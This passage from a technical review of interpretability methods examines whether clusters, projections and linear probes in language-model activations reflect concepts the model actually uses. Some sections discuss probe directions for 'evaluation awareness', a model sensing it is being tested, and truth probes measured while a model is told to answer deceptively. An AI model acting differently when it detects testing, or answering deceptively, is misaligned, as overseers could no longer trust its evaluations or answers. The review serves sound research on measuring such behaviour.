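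Many newer models are just as anisotropic. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, examined 21 models from five families. In the layers they compared, the average cosine of random pairs ranged from 0.86 to 0.99 (the value for Qwen3-8B). *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) reports averages of 0.74, 0.84 and 0.94 for three code models, each in its least anisotropic layer. The largest activations also differ greatly between models: in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) found values of about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B.

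Directions that researchers extract can have the same problem. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) compares directions for negation in four languages. In two Gemma 3 models, one outlying dimension substantially inflated the similarity between languages, so the study sets that dimension to zero before comparing the directions. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) follows Ethayarajh's approach and subtracts the average similarity of unrelated questions, which is above 0.90 in several Qwen models.

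Averaging over the tokens of a text creates two further problems. First, the first token often has a very large activation, which can dominate the average. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, with this token included, essentially any two words had a cosine similarity of about 1.000. Second, if each token's activation is a shared vector plus a part specific to that token, averaging over more tokens cancels more of the specific parts, so longer texts look more alike. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) found that the relative length of two code samples explained 72% of the variance in their similarity in CodeLlama-7B. For English sentences and their translations in Mistral-7B, relative length explained 23% of the variance for French and 33% for German.

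Anisotropy isn't necessarily bad for a model. Qwen3 and SmolLM3 were among the most anisotropic of the five model families that Holmström and colleagues tested, and they were also the best at applying English training to other languages.

### Plots that create or hide groups

A projection can mislead even if the activations themselves need no correction. t-SNE is the clearest case because its main weakness follows from its formula. It first converts the distance dᵢⱼ between points i and j into an affinity, which is the probability that i would pick j as a neighbour:

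p(j | i) = exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ² / 2σᵢ²)

It then arranges the points on the page so that their affinities there match the original ones as closely as possible. Adding a constant C to every original squared distance multiplies the numerator and every term of the sum by the same factor, exp(−C / 2σᵢ²). The factor cancels, so the affinities and the plot stay the same.

Two groups of points with a distance of 1 within each group and 3 between them have a silhouette coefficient of (3 − 1)/3, or 0.67, which indicates good separation. Adding 1,000 to the squared distances, 1 and 9, makes the distances 31.64 and 31.76 and reduces the silhouette coefficient to 0.004. The groups are now barely separated, but t-SNE can still plot them as two distinct clusters.

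Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, use this fact to prove that for any dataset with clusters, there is another with arbitrarily weak clusters and the same set of possible t-SNE plots. They also got very different t-SNE plots of 200 nearly equidistant points by changing the distances by less than 1%. t-SNE can also hide real clusters. Adding a single point at the centre of two genuine clusters turned the plot into a shapeless blob. These examples are relevant to activations because activations are high-dimensional, and points in high-dimensional data are often nearly equidistant.

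t-SNE plots have some value despite this result. In the misleading datasets, each point still has the same nearest neighbours in the same order, and earlier proofs show that t-SNE displays clusters if they are compact and far enough apart. A t-SNE plot can therefore show correctly which sentences are closest but greatly exaggerate the gap between groups. In the original space, calculating the silhouette or comparing the distances directly shows how separate the groups are.

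UMAP plots can also vary from run to run. In *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026) ran UMAP with its default settings on 31 datasets, up to 1,000 times each. On one dataset made of circles, the number of visible clusters changed between runs. On points from a single featureless cloud, the plots were almost identical every time, but all of them had dense and sparse patches that reflected noise. Repeating a plot is therefore not enough, and Nylund and colleagues recommend also adding a little noise to the data or leaving some of it out to see which groups remain.

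PCA is predictable but can discard the information that matters. Holmström and colleagues examined a published method that measures how far a model merges its languages. The method keeps the principal components that cover 98% of the variance and fits a cloud of points to each language. In Qwen3-8B, two components were enough. About 90% of tokens fitted another language's cloud better than their own, which suggests that the model hardly distinguishes its languages. But a probe on the discarded directions identified a token's language with 96% to 99% accuracy, while a probe on the two kept components, the only ones a two-dimensional plot would show, did no better than chance.

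For a similar reason, Luger and colleagues treat PCA plots of attention heads as a source of hypotheses. Two behaviours may look separate along directions that don't affect attention, or may differ only along directions the plot leaves out.

### The number of clusters

*Drawing Lines in Psychological Space* (2026) applied k-means to random data, which has no real groups, and found the highest silhouette score with ten clusters, so a researcher who chose the number of clusters by that score would have reported ten groups. The score had risen only slightly, but a chart of each cluster's average values looked like ten distinct types.

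The silhouette score can't be used to select a single cluster, because it compares each point with the nearest other cluster. *Selecting the Number of Clusters K with a Stability Trade-off* (2020) proposes a better check, which can return one cluster. It tests whether a grouping survives small changes to the data, and the paper reports that it returned one cluster for every unclustered artificial dataset tested. It takes less effort to run the original clustering procedure on shuffled or random vectors and compare the scores.

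These results matter most for claims about how many concepts a model has. Dalvi and colleagues chose 1,000 clusters for BERT by trial, so we can learn little about the model from that number. It is harder to dismiss the human judgments that most of those clusters are meaningful, since random groups of words would rarely make sense to three annotators.

### Vocabulary, dataset and format

A cluster that exists in the original space may still reflect something other than the concept the researcher intended. Sentences about cheating differ from sentences about honesty in vocabulary, and often in length and source. Comparing the activations with a classifier that uses only the words shows how much of the clustering such differences could explain.

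*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) made this comparison for evaluation awareness, the supposed ability of a model to tell that someone is testing it. Researchers often measure it on a set of 400 texts, where the "testing" examples are artificial multiple-choice questions and the "deployment" examples are real requests from users. A classifier that only counted words separated the two classes with an AUROC of 0.993, compared with 0.515 after shuffling the labels. Words such as "choice" and "would" indicated testing, while "write" and "message" indicated deployment. A direction that responded only to the multiple-choice format would therefore seem to detect evaluation awareness. Because the classifier used only the texts, the result does not show whether a model also represents being tested.

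Differences in text length alone can produce apparent clusters. In *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models*, the similarity between a programming language and English closely followed the average length of the code, with a rank correlation of up to 0.96 in Qwen2.5-Coder. Without a check on length, one might have concluded that the model represents some programming languages as more English-like than others.

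The concept a neuron seems to represent can also change with the dataset. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues looked for the sentences that most strongly activated single neurons, meaning single entries in BERT's activations. A neuron's top sentences in one dataset often had an obvious theme, but its top sentences in a different dataset had another theme that seemed just as clear. The same thing happened with directions that combine many neurons.

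"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" describes how a direction in the model's embedding space can seem to encode a single simple concept when it doesn't. The paper traces this illusion partly to the datasets, each of which covers only a narrow slice of English, and partly to the geometry of the space. Sentences with similar meanings tend to lie close together, so the ten sentences furthest along almost any direction may be neighbours and share a theme, even if the direction as a whole has no simple meaning. In a collection of questions, those ten might be about money, and in a collection of novels, they might come from scenes of farewell. Testing a proposed concept on several datasets, and on moderate as well as extreme activations, guards against this mistake.

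### Control tasks

A probe can score well by memorising that "dog" is a noun and "ran" is a verb. This works with any activation that identifies the word.

Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They give every word type a random label, which it keeps wherever it occurs, and train an identical probe on the random labels. Since nothing about language can help with this control task, the probe can succeed only by memorising words. They call the difference in accuracy selectivity:

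selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

For example, a probe that scores 95% on parts of speech and 90% on random labels has a selectivity of 5 points, so most of its success could be memorisation. A simpler probe that scores 93% and 50% on the same tasks has a selectivity of 43 points, so it is better evidence about the model despite its lower accuracy.

Li and Subramani applied the test to 25 models, from BERT to models with about 8 billion parameters. They trained one probe to recognise inflection, such as the past tense in "walked". In English, its accuracy was about 0.9 to 1.0 in every layer, and its selectivity was 0.4 to 0.6. They trained another to identify the base word, "walk". Its accuracy was also high in early layers, at 0.8 to 1.0, but its selectivity was close to zero. Both properties seem equally well established if judged by accuracy alone.

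Zero selectivity doesn't prove that the models have no information about the base word. Matching "walked" to "walk" depends largely on recognising word forms, which also helps on the control task, so the two probes would score alike even if the models had that information. Li and Subramani add that identifying base words involves far more possible answers than identifying inflections. They also found that small nonlinear networks were generally less selective than linear probes, although the networks identified base words slightly more accurately at most depths.

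Control tasks need an adjustment when researchers use the difference between two average activations as a direction instead of training a classifier. Noël keeps the pairs of prompts that define the direction but randomly flips which member of each pair counts as positive, so the resulting direction should carry no information about evaluation. A common score for evaluation awareness is the largest distance of the AUROC from 0.5 in any layer. Because this score is a maximum over dozens of layers, it can be high by chance, and the random directions scored between 70% and 116% of the published values. For Qwen2.5-7B, the published score was 0.190, but random directions averaged 0.220 or 0.203, depending on the prompt format.

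### Networks that have learned nothing

Another baseline is a network with the same architecture and random weights. It has learned nothing about language, so anything a probe finds there must come from the input, the architecture or the probe. The same token still starts from the same embedding each time, and random layers usually turn similar inputs into similar activations. Identical or similar texts can therefore form clusters even after many random layers.

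*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap et al., 2025) extended this baseline to features. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of random and trained transformers. An automated procedure then used a language model to describe each feature and scored the description by how well it predicted where the feature would be active. Features from random and trained transformers received similar scores.

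This is a serious problem for the score, because a feature that responds to one token is easy to describe in any network. It is a smaller problem for features in general, because the trained model may still have features for abstract concepts that the random one lacks, and an average score would not show them. To test whether a feature comes from training, researchers can compare it with the best features from a random network, using a test that a single-token feature would fail.

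### Probes that pick up a second concept

Neither baseline rules out a probe that has learned something close to the intended concept. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, calls the unwanted concept a nuisance and shows why accuracy can't detect it. Let T be 1 if the service in a restaurant was good and 0 if it was bad, and let N be the same for the food. Compare two scores:

s₁ = T and s₂ = T + 0.8N

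Under s₁, a review scores 1 if the service is good and 0 if it is bad. Under s₂, a review with good service scores 1 or 1.8 and one with bad service scores 0 or 0.8, depending on the food. Both rank every review with good service above every review with bad service, so both have a perfect AUROC of 1. But improving the food raises s₂ by 0.8, almost as much as improving the service does.

To see how often this happens, Klein trained many linear probes on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, using data in which the concept and the nuisance agreed 90% of the time. Klein then edited texts so that only the nuisance changed, and kept the edits that two language models both classified as valid. The table shows how far these edits moved a probe's score, as a percentage of the gap between the two classes it was supposed to separate. It includes only probes whose accuracy was statistically equivalent to that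 of the best probe.

| Intended concept | Edited nuisance | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of service | Quality of food | 54–83 | 25–63 |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 9–42 | 11–33 |
| Negative product review | First-person wording | 11–22 | 6–25 |
| Negative product review | Negation | 3–12 | 2–11 |

Equally accurate probes can therefore measure quite different mixtures, and the last two rows suggest why. Words such as "not" are more common in negative reviews, while "I" and "my" are about equally common in positive and negative ones. But once the training data linked first-person wording to negative reviews, that wording affected the probes at least as much as negation did. The probes had learned a correlation from the training set that does not exist in natural reviews.

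When the concept and nuisance were independent in the training data, the average shift mostly disappeared, although scores for individual restaurant reviews still changed. Without balanced data, researchers can choose among probes by testing them on cases where the concept and nuisance conflict, such as good service with bad food. Klein did this and also removed the nuisance direction before training. The effect of food on Qwen's service score fell from 69% to 34%, and the effect of gender on its occupation score fell from 22% to 3%, with almost no loss of accuracy.

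Someone has to name the nuisance before using the method. Emotional charge is an obvious candidate for Reblitz-Richardson's moral directions, and the matching edit would make a sentence more or less emotional without changing its moral content.

### Directions that depend on the prompt

Noël's main experiment varied the prompts that define a direction. It used six prompts that tell a model it is being evaluated and six that suggest ordinary use, which gives 36 pairs. Every prompt contained exactly the same tasks. If the resulting direction represents the model's sense of being tested, the wording should matter little.

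Two directions from the same pair of prompts but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Two directions from different pairs averaged 0.37, an angle of about 68°. Adding more tasks therefore barely changes the direction, while rewording the prompts changes it a lot. This was true of all ten models on average, and also when Noël used only the last token's activation.

The wording of the prompts also determined whether larger models seemed more or less aware of being tested. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, the correlation between score and model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 depending on the pair of prompts, and was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15. Two published studies had found opposite trends, and both results fall within this range. Four models is a small sample, but each pair's trend was largely reproducible on separate halves of the test texts, and both positive and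 negative trends also appeared in the Qwen3 and OLMo 2 families. Consistent differences between the Qwen2.5 models accounted for 0.8% of the variation in the score.

The title of Noël's paper slightly overstates the geometric result. In a space with this many dimensions, a cosine of 0.37 is far above chance, and all the wordings shared 27% of the variance in the directions. That shared part might represent evaluation, or something else the prompts have in common. Finding out which requires many prompts. Noël estimates that ranking models reliably would take about nine, if the models differ as much as the published scores suggest. The same method produces directions for truthfulness and refusal, so a truth direction from one template also needs to be tested with many prompts.

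### Findings that survive the checks

Some results become stronger after correction. Earlier work had suggested that the last layers of models such as GPT-2 lose information about word meaning, because cosine similarities there hardly matched human judgments. Timkey and van Schijndel found that, after standardisation, these layers matched human judgments at least as well as the middle layers did. The last layers still contained information about meaning, but a few dimensions had obscured it in the cosine similarities.

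Inflection passes the control task in all six languages that Li and Subramani studied. The reasoning operations found by Jeong and colleagues also pass a comparison with classifiers that see only words or position, though by a modest margin in one of the three models. The evidence on evaluation awareness is mixed. One published correlation between awareness and model size fell only from 0.60 to 0.56 when Noël corrected for choosing the best layer, but the data did not allow the stricter test with random directions. A second published claim, that the best layer moves as models grow, was not supported, because resampling the test texts alone typically shifted the best layer across 26% of the network.

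Some geometric measures also predict behaviour. Holmström and colleagues tested a score for how often each token's five nearest neighbours in the full activation space come from other languages. The score needs no projection, and subtracting the mean activation changed it by only 0.003 on average. Across the 21 models, it had a rank correlation of 0.90 with how well a model trained on English tasks performed in other languages. The correlation held on all five tasks, within model families, and after adjusting for model size. A common cause, such as more varied training data, could still explain it, but an artefact of the analysis would be unlikely to predict performance so well.

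Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, used control tasks to test whether the directions a probe finds matter to the model's training objective. They studied 12 properties, including parts of speech and types of noun, at 19 points in the training of two Pythia models. For each property, they measured how sensitive the model's prediction error was to changes along the probe's directions, relative to changes along random directions. They then subtracted the same measure for a probe trained on random labels. From the 64th training step onwards, the difference was positive in 90% of the measurements on the larger model. The directions for real properties therefore tend to matter more to next-token prediction than directions that only help a probe memorise words.

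## Whether a model uses the concepts that can be read from it

A concept can pass every check on its geometry and still have no effect on a model's output, because later layers respond to only some of the directions in an activation. Suppose an activation has two entries, one for whether a sentence is in the past tense and one for whether it is a question, and the rest of the model computes 0 × (tense) + 3 × (question). A probe can recover the tense perfectly, but changing that entry from 1 to −1 does not change the output.

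### Information that a task does not require

Networks can store information that doesn't help with the task they are trained on. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to tell whether two strings of the letters a and b begin with the same letter. They inserted a c after the first letter in a random half of the strings. The c was irrelevant to the task, but a probe on the trained network's vectors detected it well above chance. Smaller networks did the task equally well but stored less information about the c, so spare capacity seems to be part of the cause.

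Ravichander and colleagues found the same with natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They trained networks only on sentence pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe recovered the tense of new sentences with 82.8% accuracy from one such network and 82.9% from a network trained on the same number of ordinary pairs. Guessing would give 50%. Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. In networks trained on the full data, starting with random word vectors instead lowered the probe's accuracy from 82.5% to 61.4%.

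These were small networks with one narrow task. A language model has to predict all kinds of text, so few linguistic properties are completely useless to it. Tense, for example, helps it predict much of this text. For a language model, it makes more sense to ask which outputs a property affects and at which layer.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed removing a property from a model's activations and measuring what the model can no longer do. They applied the method to BERT's ability to predict words:

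1. Train a linear probe to predict the property, such as part of speech, from the activations.
2. Project out the direction the probe relies on. For a direction w of length 1, the activation h becomes h − (w·h)w. With w = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), the dot product is 2, so h becomes (0.8, −0.6), and its dot product with w is zero.
3. Train a new probe on the result, remove its directions too, and repeat until no linear probe does more than one point better than always guessing the most common label.
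4. Run the rest of the model on the altered activations and measure how often it predicts the right word.
5. Remove the same number of random directions from the original activations, as a control for general damage.
6. Give the model the correct label as an extra input and retrain its output layer. If accuracy recovers, the loss of that property is enough to explain the damage.

The following table shows the results for BERT's last layer when the word to be predicted was visible in the text. The intact model predicted the word correctly about 94% of the time. All figures except the number of directions are percentages.

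| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed, of 768 | Word accuracy without random directions | Word accuracy without the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 585 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 264 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
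| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

A probe could detect where phrases start and end far better than the 59% that guessing would give, but BERT predicted words just as well without this information. Coarse parts of speech are the clearest example of a concept that BERT uses. Removing them lowered accuracy by 32 points, compared with about 4 for removing random directions, and accuracy recovered when Elazar and colleagues gave the labels back. The errors were also consistent with losing this information. When BERT had to infer a hidden word, its accuracy on determiners such as "the" fell from 82.3% to 16.6%, but on nouns only from 42.9% to 34.3%. BERT replaced function words with content words, such as "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say".

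The result for grammatical relations is much weaker than it looks, because removing 738 of 768 directions leaves hardly any of the activation, and removing random directions did nearly as much harm. When the word was hidden, both removals lowered accuracy to 4.7%.

Elazar and colleagues conclude that a probe's accuracy does not indicate how important a property is to the model, since the two were almost uncorrelated across the six properties. Six is a small number, but the result for phrase boundaries alone shows that high probe accuracy doesn't guarantee use. BERT may still use phrase boundaries before the last layer, since removing them from the middle layers lowered its accuracy at predicting hidden words.

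### Removing too much or too little

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, object that a probe may rely on features that merely accompany a concept. Removing the direction the probe finds can then destroy information needed for the task and still leave some of the concept behind.

A single projection can delete too much from some activations and too little from others. Let an activation be (c, m), where c is the concept, m is something else the task needs, and each is 1 or −1. If c and m are always equal in the probe's training texts, they predict the concept equally well, and the probe learns the direction (1, 1)/√2. Projecting this direction out turns (1, 1) into (0, 0), which deletes m along with c and makes the concept look more important to the model than it is. If c and m differ in a new text, the activation (1, −1)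 is at right angles to the direction, so the projection leaves it unchanged. The concept is still there, which makes it look less important than it is.

Elazar and colleagues had recognised both risks. Their method removes only the information that a linear probe can find, and later layers can sometimes rebuild it from what remains. When they removed information about coarse parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the words left visible, probes on later layers lost only about 6 to 13 points.

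Random directions may also be too weak a control. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) studied whether a model's explanation of its answer draws on the answer's real cause. The cause was a sentence claiming that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option, which made three models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. In one model, a direction that predicted the named option very accurately (R² of 0.95) had a clearly larger effect on the explanation than a random direction matched to the spread of the activations. But a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels produced 61% to 76% of that effect, so most of the effect didn't depend on which option the sentence named. Elazar and colleagues did not compare their removals with scrambled labels, so some of the damage they measured could also be unrelated to the concept they removed.

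Researchers can avoid part of the problem by changing a property's value instead of deleting the property. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes a method called AlterRep that does this for relative clauses. When researchers changed the information in BERT's activations about where a clause ends, the model's choice between singular and plural verbs changed as English grammar predicts.

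### Othello-GPT

The best-known success with replacement comes from *Emergent World Representations*, in which Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT model on lists of legal moves in Othello, a board game where players place discs and flip their opponent's. According to BlueDot's *causal probes*, the model takes the moves so far and computes a probability for each square as the next move. The model never receives the board or the rules, but nonlinear probes recovered from its activations whether each square was blank, black or white.

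Li and colleagues then altered the activations until the probe detected a different disc on one square, and let the model continue. The model favoured moves that were legal on the edited board, even when no legal game could have produced that board. This is unusually good evidence that the model uses the board state the probe detects, because flipping one disc changes which moves are legal, and general damage to the activations would be very unlikely to shift the model's predictions to match.

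Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) later introduced the "mine" and "yours" labels, with which linear probes succeed. Linear probes had done badly with colours because the model predicts moves for both players. A black disc is "mine" on black's turn and "yours" on white's, so the direction for "mine" corresponds to black on one move and white on the next. Adding a simple "mine" or "yours" direction to the activation was enough to change which player the model treated as a disc's owner.

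The linear probes' early failure was therefore due to faulty labels and was not evidence that the model lacked a representation of the board. The experiment was also easier with Othello than it would be with a concept like honesty, because Othello's rules determine exactly which moves should follow from an edited board. There is no comparable standard for what a model should write if it represents a statement as slightly less honest.

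### Truth probes and the features behind them

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined an existing truth probe in Gemma-2-9B. They gave the model true and false statements, told it to answer deceptively, and measured whether it preferred "True" or "False". A sparse autoencoder let them write the probe's score as a sum over features,

w·h ≈ Σᵢ fᵢ(w·dᵢ)

where w is the probe's direction, dᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ is how active that feature is. They ranked 16,384 features by the size of w·dᵢ, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to each. Only 12 of the top 100 features appeared in both rankings, though chance would give fewer than one.

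They then removed 16 features at a time from different groups. Removing features that ranked high in both rankings changed the answer for 13% of statements, compared with 6% for features that ranked high only for the probe and 1% for random features. Removing 54 shared features changed the answer for 27%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the removals had not simply broken it.

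Some of this difference is unsurprising, since Tiwari and colleagues chose the shared features partly because the answer was sensitive to them. In a more informative test, they selected 16 features by their contribution to the probe's score on real statements. Removing these changed 17.6% of answers, more than removing the shared features did. This selection takes activity into account, which the size of w·dᵢ does not, and a feature with a large weight adds nothing to the score if it is never active. The features that produced the probe's scores therefore did affect the answers, even though the probe's weights were a poor guide to the features the model uses.

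The intervention also did not make the model more truthful. In a sample of 800 statements, removing the shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". This shows that the features help produce the answer "True", which is not quite the same as representing that a statement is true.

A truth probe in Minerva-7B had no such effect. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) examined 25 prompts on which the model suppressed a true answer that other measurements could detect inside it. Ablating the probe's direction never restored the true answer and changed the output on only 3 prompts, the same number as ablating an unrelated token's direction. Ablating the direction of the false answer's token restored the true answer on 11.

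### Readable before causal

Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, followed the gap between reading and use through training. The study covered six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points between steps 1,000 and 143,000. On four families of task it measured three things:

- how well a probe could recover a target variable from the activations;
- how well the model's own output scores distinguished the right answers;
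- how much those scores changed when Xun added the probe's direction to the activation, compared with random directions of the same length.

The probes had an AUROC of at least 0.99 at every model size from the first checkpoint. The models' own answers took much longer to become accurate. In the 12-billion-parameter model, their AUROC rose from 0.524 to 0.909 and passed 0.9 only at the last checkpoint. Steering had no detectable effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint. It was harmful in four of the other five, all within the first 2,000 steps. It helped only in the largest model at step 8,000, and that effect was gone by step 16,000. By chance alone, about two of the 48 results would fall outside the range Xun counts as no effect.

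The paper's subtitle is *Internal Representations Become Readable Before They Become Causal*, but in these experiments the directions hardly became causal at all. The largest model still learned to give better answers, so information about the right answer reached its output by some route. The direction that had no effect was the one a probe uses to detect the variable. Yao and colleagues' distinction between a readout and a displacement may explain this, since the best direction for detecting a concept can differ from the direction in which the concept moves an activation.

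The size of the edit might also help to explain the early harm. In the largest model, the typical strength of the activation along the probe's direction grew from 0.038 to 2.16 during training, so an added step of length 1 is about 26 times the normal strength at the first checkpoint but less than half of it at the last. In the 43 null cases, Xun also tried other strengths and found no effect. A replication on two OLMo-2 models showed the same pattern more faintly, and Xun rates it as weak.

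Wang and colleagues found nearly the opposite order in two models from the same family. For 11 of their 12 properties in the smaller model and 9 in the larger, the prediction error became especially sensitive to a property's directions before the property's decodability rose fastest. In the larger model, this sensitivity mostly peaked between steps 64 and 1,000 for grammatical and semantic categories, before Xun's first checkpoint. Wang and colleagues also studied different concepts from Xun. A part of speech affects predictions almost everywhere in a text, whereas Xun's variables concern a choice between answers in an artificial format. The results are compatible if models learn early to use information that helps predict most next words, and use other readable information late or never, but neither study tested this explanation.

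### Separate paths for concepts and words

A model may also represent a concept without needing it for the next word. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, give the example of a harassment report that quotes a toxic message and continues "The platform…". The model can recognise the toxicity but predict the harmless word "removed". Researchers usually trace which features raised the score of the next token. Palit and colleagues traced which features raised the score of a concept probe, a method they call concept-targeted attribution. They built both traces for each prompt, removed the features that appeared in only one of them or in both, and measured the effects. The table gives their results for Gemma-2-2B:

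| Features removed | Toxicity score | Next token changed | Truthfulness score | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Only in the concept's trace | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Only in the token's trace | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| In both traces | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

Removing toxicity's own features cut the probe's score by more than half but did not change any next token. Palit and colleagues conclude that the mechanisms that represent a concept are separable from those that produce output.

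That claim is too general to cover truthfulness. Most of the truthfulness score depended on features that appeared in both traces, and removing those features changed two-thirds of the next tokens. In a second model, Llama-3.2-1B, removing the features found only in the concept's trace left the truthfulness score unchanged. Palit and colleagues acknowledge that the separation is weaker for this concept and suggest that checking facts uses some of the same mechanisms as generating text.

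The design also makes a separation more likely to appear, because it removes exactly the features that the other trace left out. None of the four conditions removed an equal number of random features, so it is hard to tell how much of the 100% was due to the amount removed. The next token is also a narrow test of use, because information about toxicity that has no effect on "removed" could still determine whether the model condemns the message two sentences later.

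### Logical validity

Logical validity is closer to what people mean by reasoning than toxicity is. Muthya Sudheendra and Srivastava (2026) found that validity can be decoded from a model's activations but is dissociated from the model's behaviour. Klein cites their work as a further sign that a probe can be accurate even if the model doesn't use the information the probe decodes. Such a model may be ignoring the information, or using it and giving the wrong answer for another reason.

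*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) makes a good case for the second possibility in a model with 0.6 billion parameters. The model judged 1,200 conclusions, half of them valid, and answered "yes" to every one. Probes separated valid from invalid conclusions with a score of 0.96, and still scored 0.90 when the invalid conclusions contained the same words as the valid ones. By the usual argument, this would mean that the model represents validity but doesn't use it.

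However, the model's score for "yes" exceeded its score for "no" by more when a conclusion was valid, and this difference separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.89. Suppose the difference is 5 for valid conclusions and 4 for invalid ones. The model then always answers "yes", although moving the cut-off from 0 to 4.5 would make every answer correct. The output scores therefore contained information about validity, but a strong bias towards "yes" hid it in the answers. Across 90 configurations of five models, accuracy depended largely on how far the cut-off was from its best value, with a rank correlation of −0.93.

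*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports observations in Qwen models that also fit a default answer overriding information the model could have used. Some apparent gaps between the information that can be read from a model and the information it uses may therefore come from measuring only its final choice. Xun's second measurement avoids this problem because it uses the output scores. Tiwari and colleagues count an effect only when the answer flips, so they could miss a feature that shifts the scores without changing the answer.

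### Clusters offered as evidence of reasoning

How often a model uses the concepts that can be decoded from it varies with the model and the concept. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested relations between narrower and broader categories. In two Llama models, the broader category could be decoded fairly well, and intervening on its representation changed predictions fairly reliably. In Qwen3 14B, decoding often worked well but the interventions had a weak effect. *Representation Without Control* (2026) found a readable direction in Gemma for an effect from behavioural economics, but steering along it failed to control the model's choices.

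In Mistral-7B, by contrast, a direction that detects unanswerable questions also controlled whether the model treated a question as unanswerable. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) reports that this direction changed the response 33 to 44 percentage points more often than a random direction of the same size. The study covered 24 combinations of model, dataset and direction of change. Ten met its standard for a strong effect, another 10 showed a weaker positive effect, and 4 had too few cases to judge.

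Knowing a task's structure doesn't show which decodable information a model uses to solve it. To follow balanced brackets, a model needs to keep track of which bracket to close next. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* reports that nesting depth, distance and the most recent open bracket were all decodable but had different causal roles. The study intervened on both attention patterns and activations, so the difference between decodability and use matters for both kinds of evidence.

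Jeong and colleagues identified a cluster of deductive steps, which shows that a model's activations distinguish deduction from arithmetic. To find out whether the model uses this distinction when it deduces, researchers could remove the deduction direction during a proof and check whether its deductions go wrong while its arithmetic remains correct. They would need to repeat the test with a direction fitted to shuffled labels, and measure the output scores as well as the final answers. If nothing changed, the model might still be using a nonlinear copy of the information or a different layer. If only the deductions failed, the result would be much better evidence of reasoning than a plot of the cluster, though researchers would still not know the steps of that reasoning.

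Failing to read a concept from a model is also weak evidence that the model doesn't use it. *Steerable but Not Decodable* studies function vectors, which can make a model perform a task such as giving opposites. Some of these vectors produced the right behaviour more than 90% of the time, but converting them directly into scores for output tokens gave incoherent lists of words. A researcher who relied on these lists would have dismissed vectors that controlled the model's behaviour, though a trained probe might have detected what the conversion missed.

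## The view that interventions must test what patterns suggest

A concept can be detected inside a model without affecting its answers, so many researchers treat attention patterns and embedding clusters only as sources of hypotheses. They don't accept a claim about the model's reasoning until someone has changed the relevant part of the model and seen the predicted result.

### Harding's conditions for representation

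Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gives this view a philosophical form. Suppose BERT wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it mistook "waltzes" for a verb. To test this, we need to know what it would mean for BERT to represent a word as a verb. Harding proposes three conditions on the activations a model produces while it performs a task:

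- Information: the activations carry information about the property, here part of speech.
- Use: the model uses that information to perform the task.
- Misrepresentation: it is possible, at least in principle, for an activation to get the property wrong.

A successful probe satisfies the first condition. The information that activations h carry about a property Z is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z beforehand and H(Z | h) is what remains once h is known. A probe's expected loss can't be lower than H(Z | h). If singular and plural subjects are equally common, H(Z) is 1 bit, and a probe with an average loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about number.

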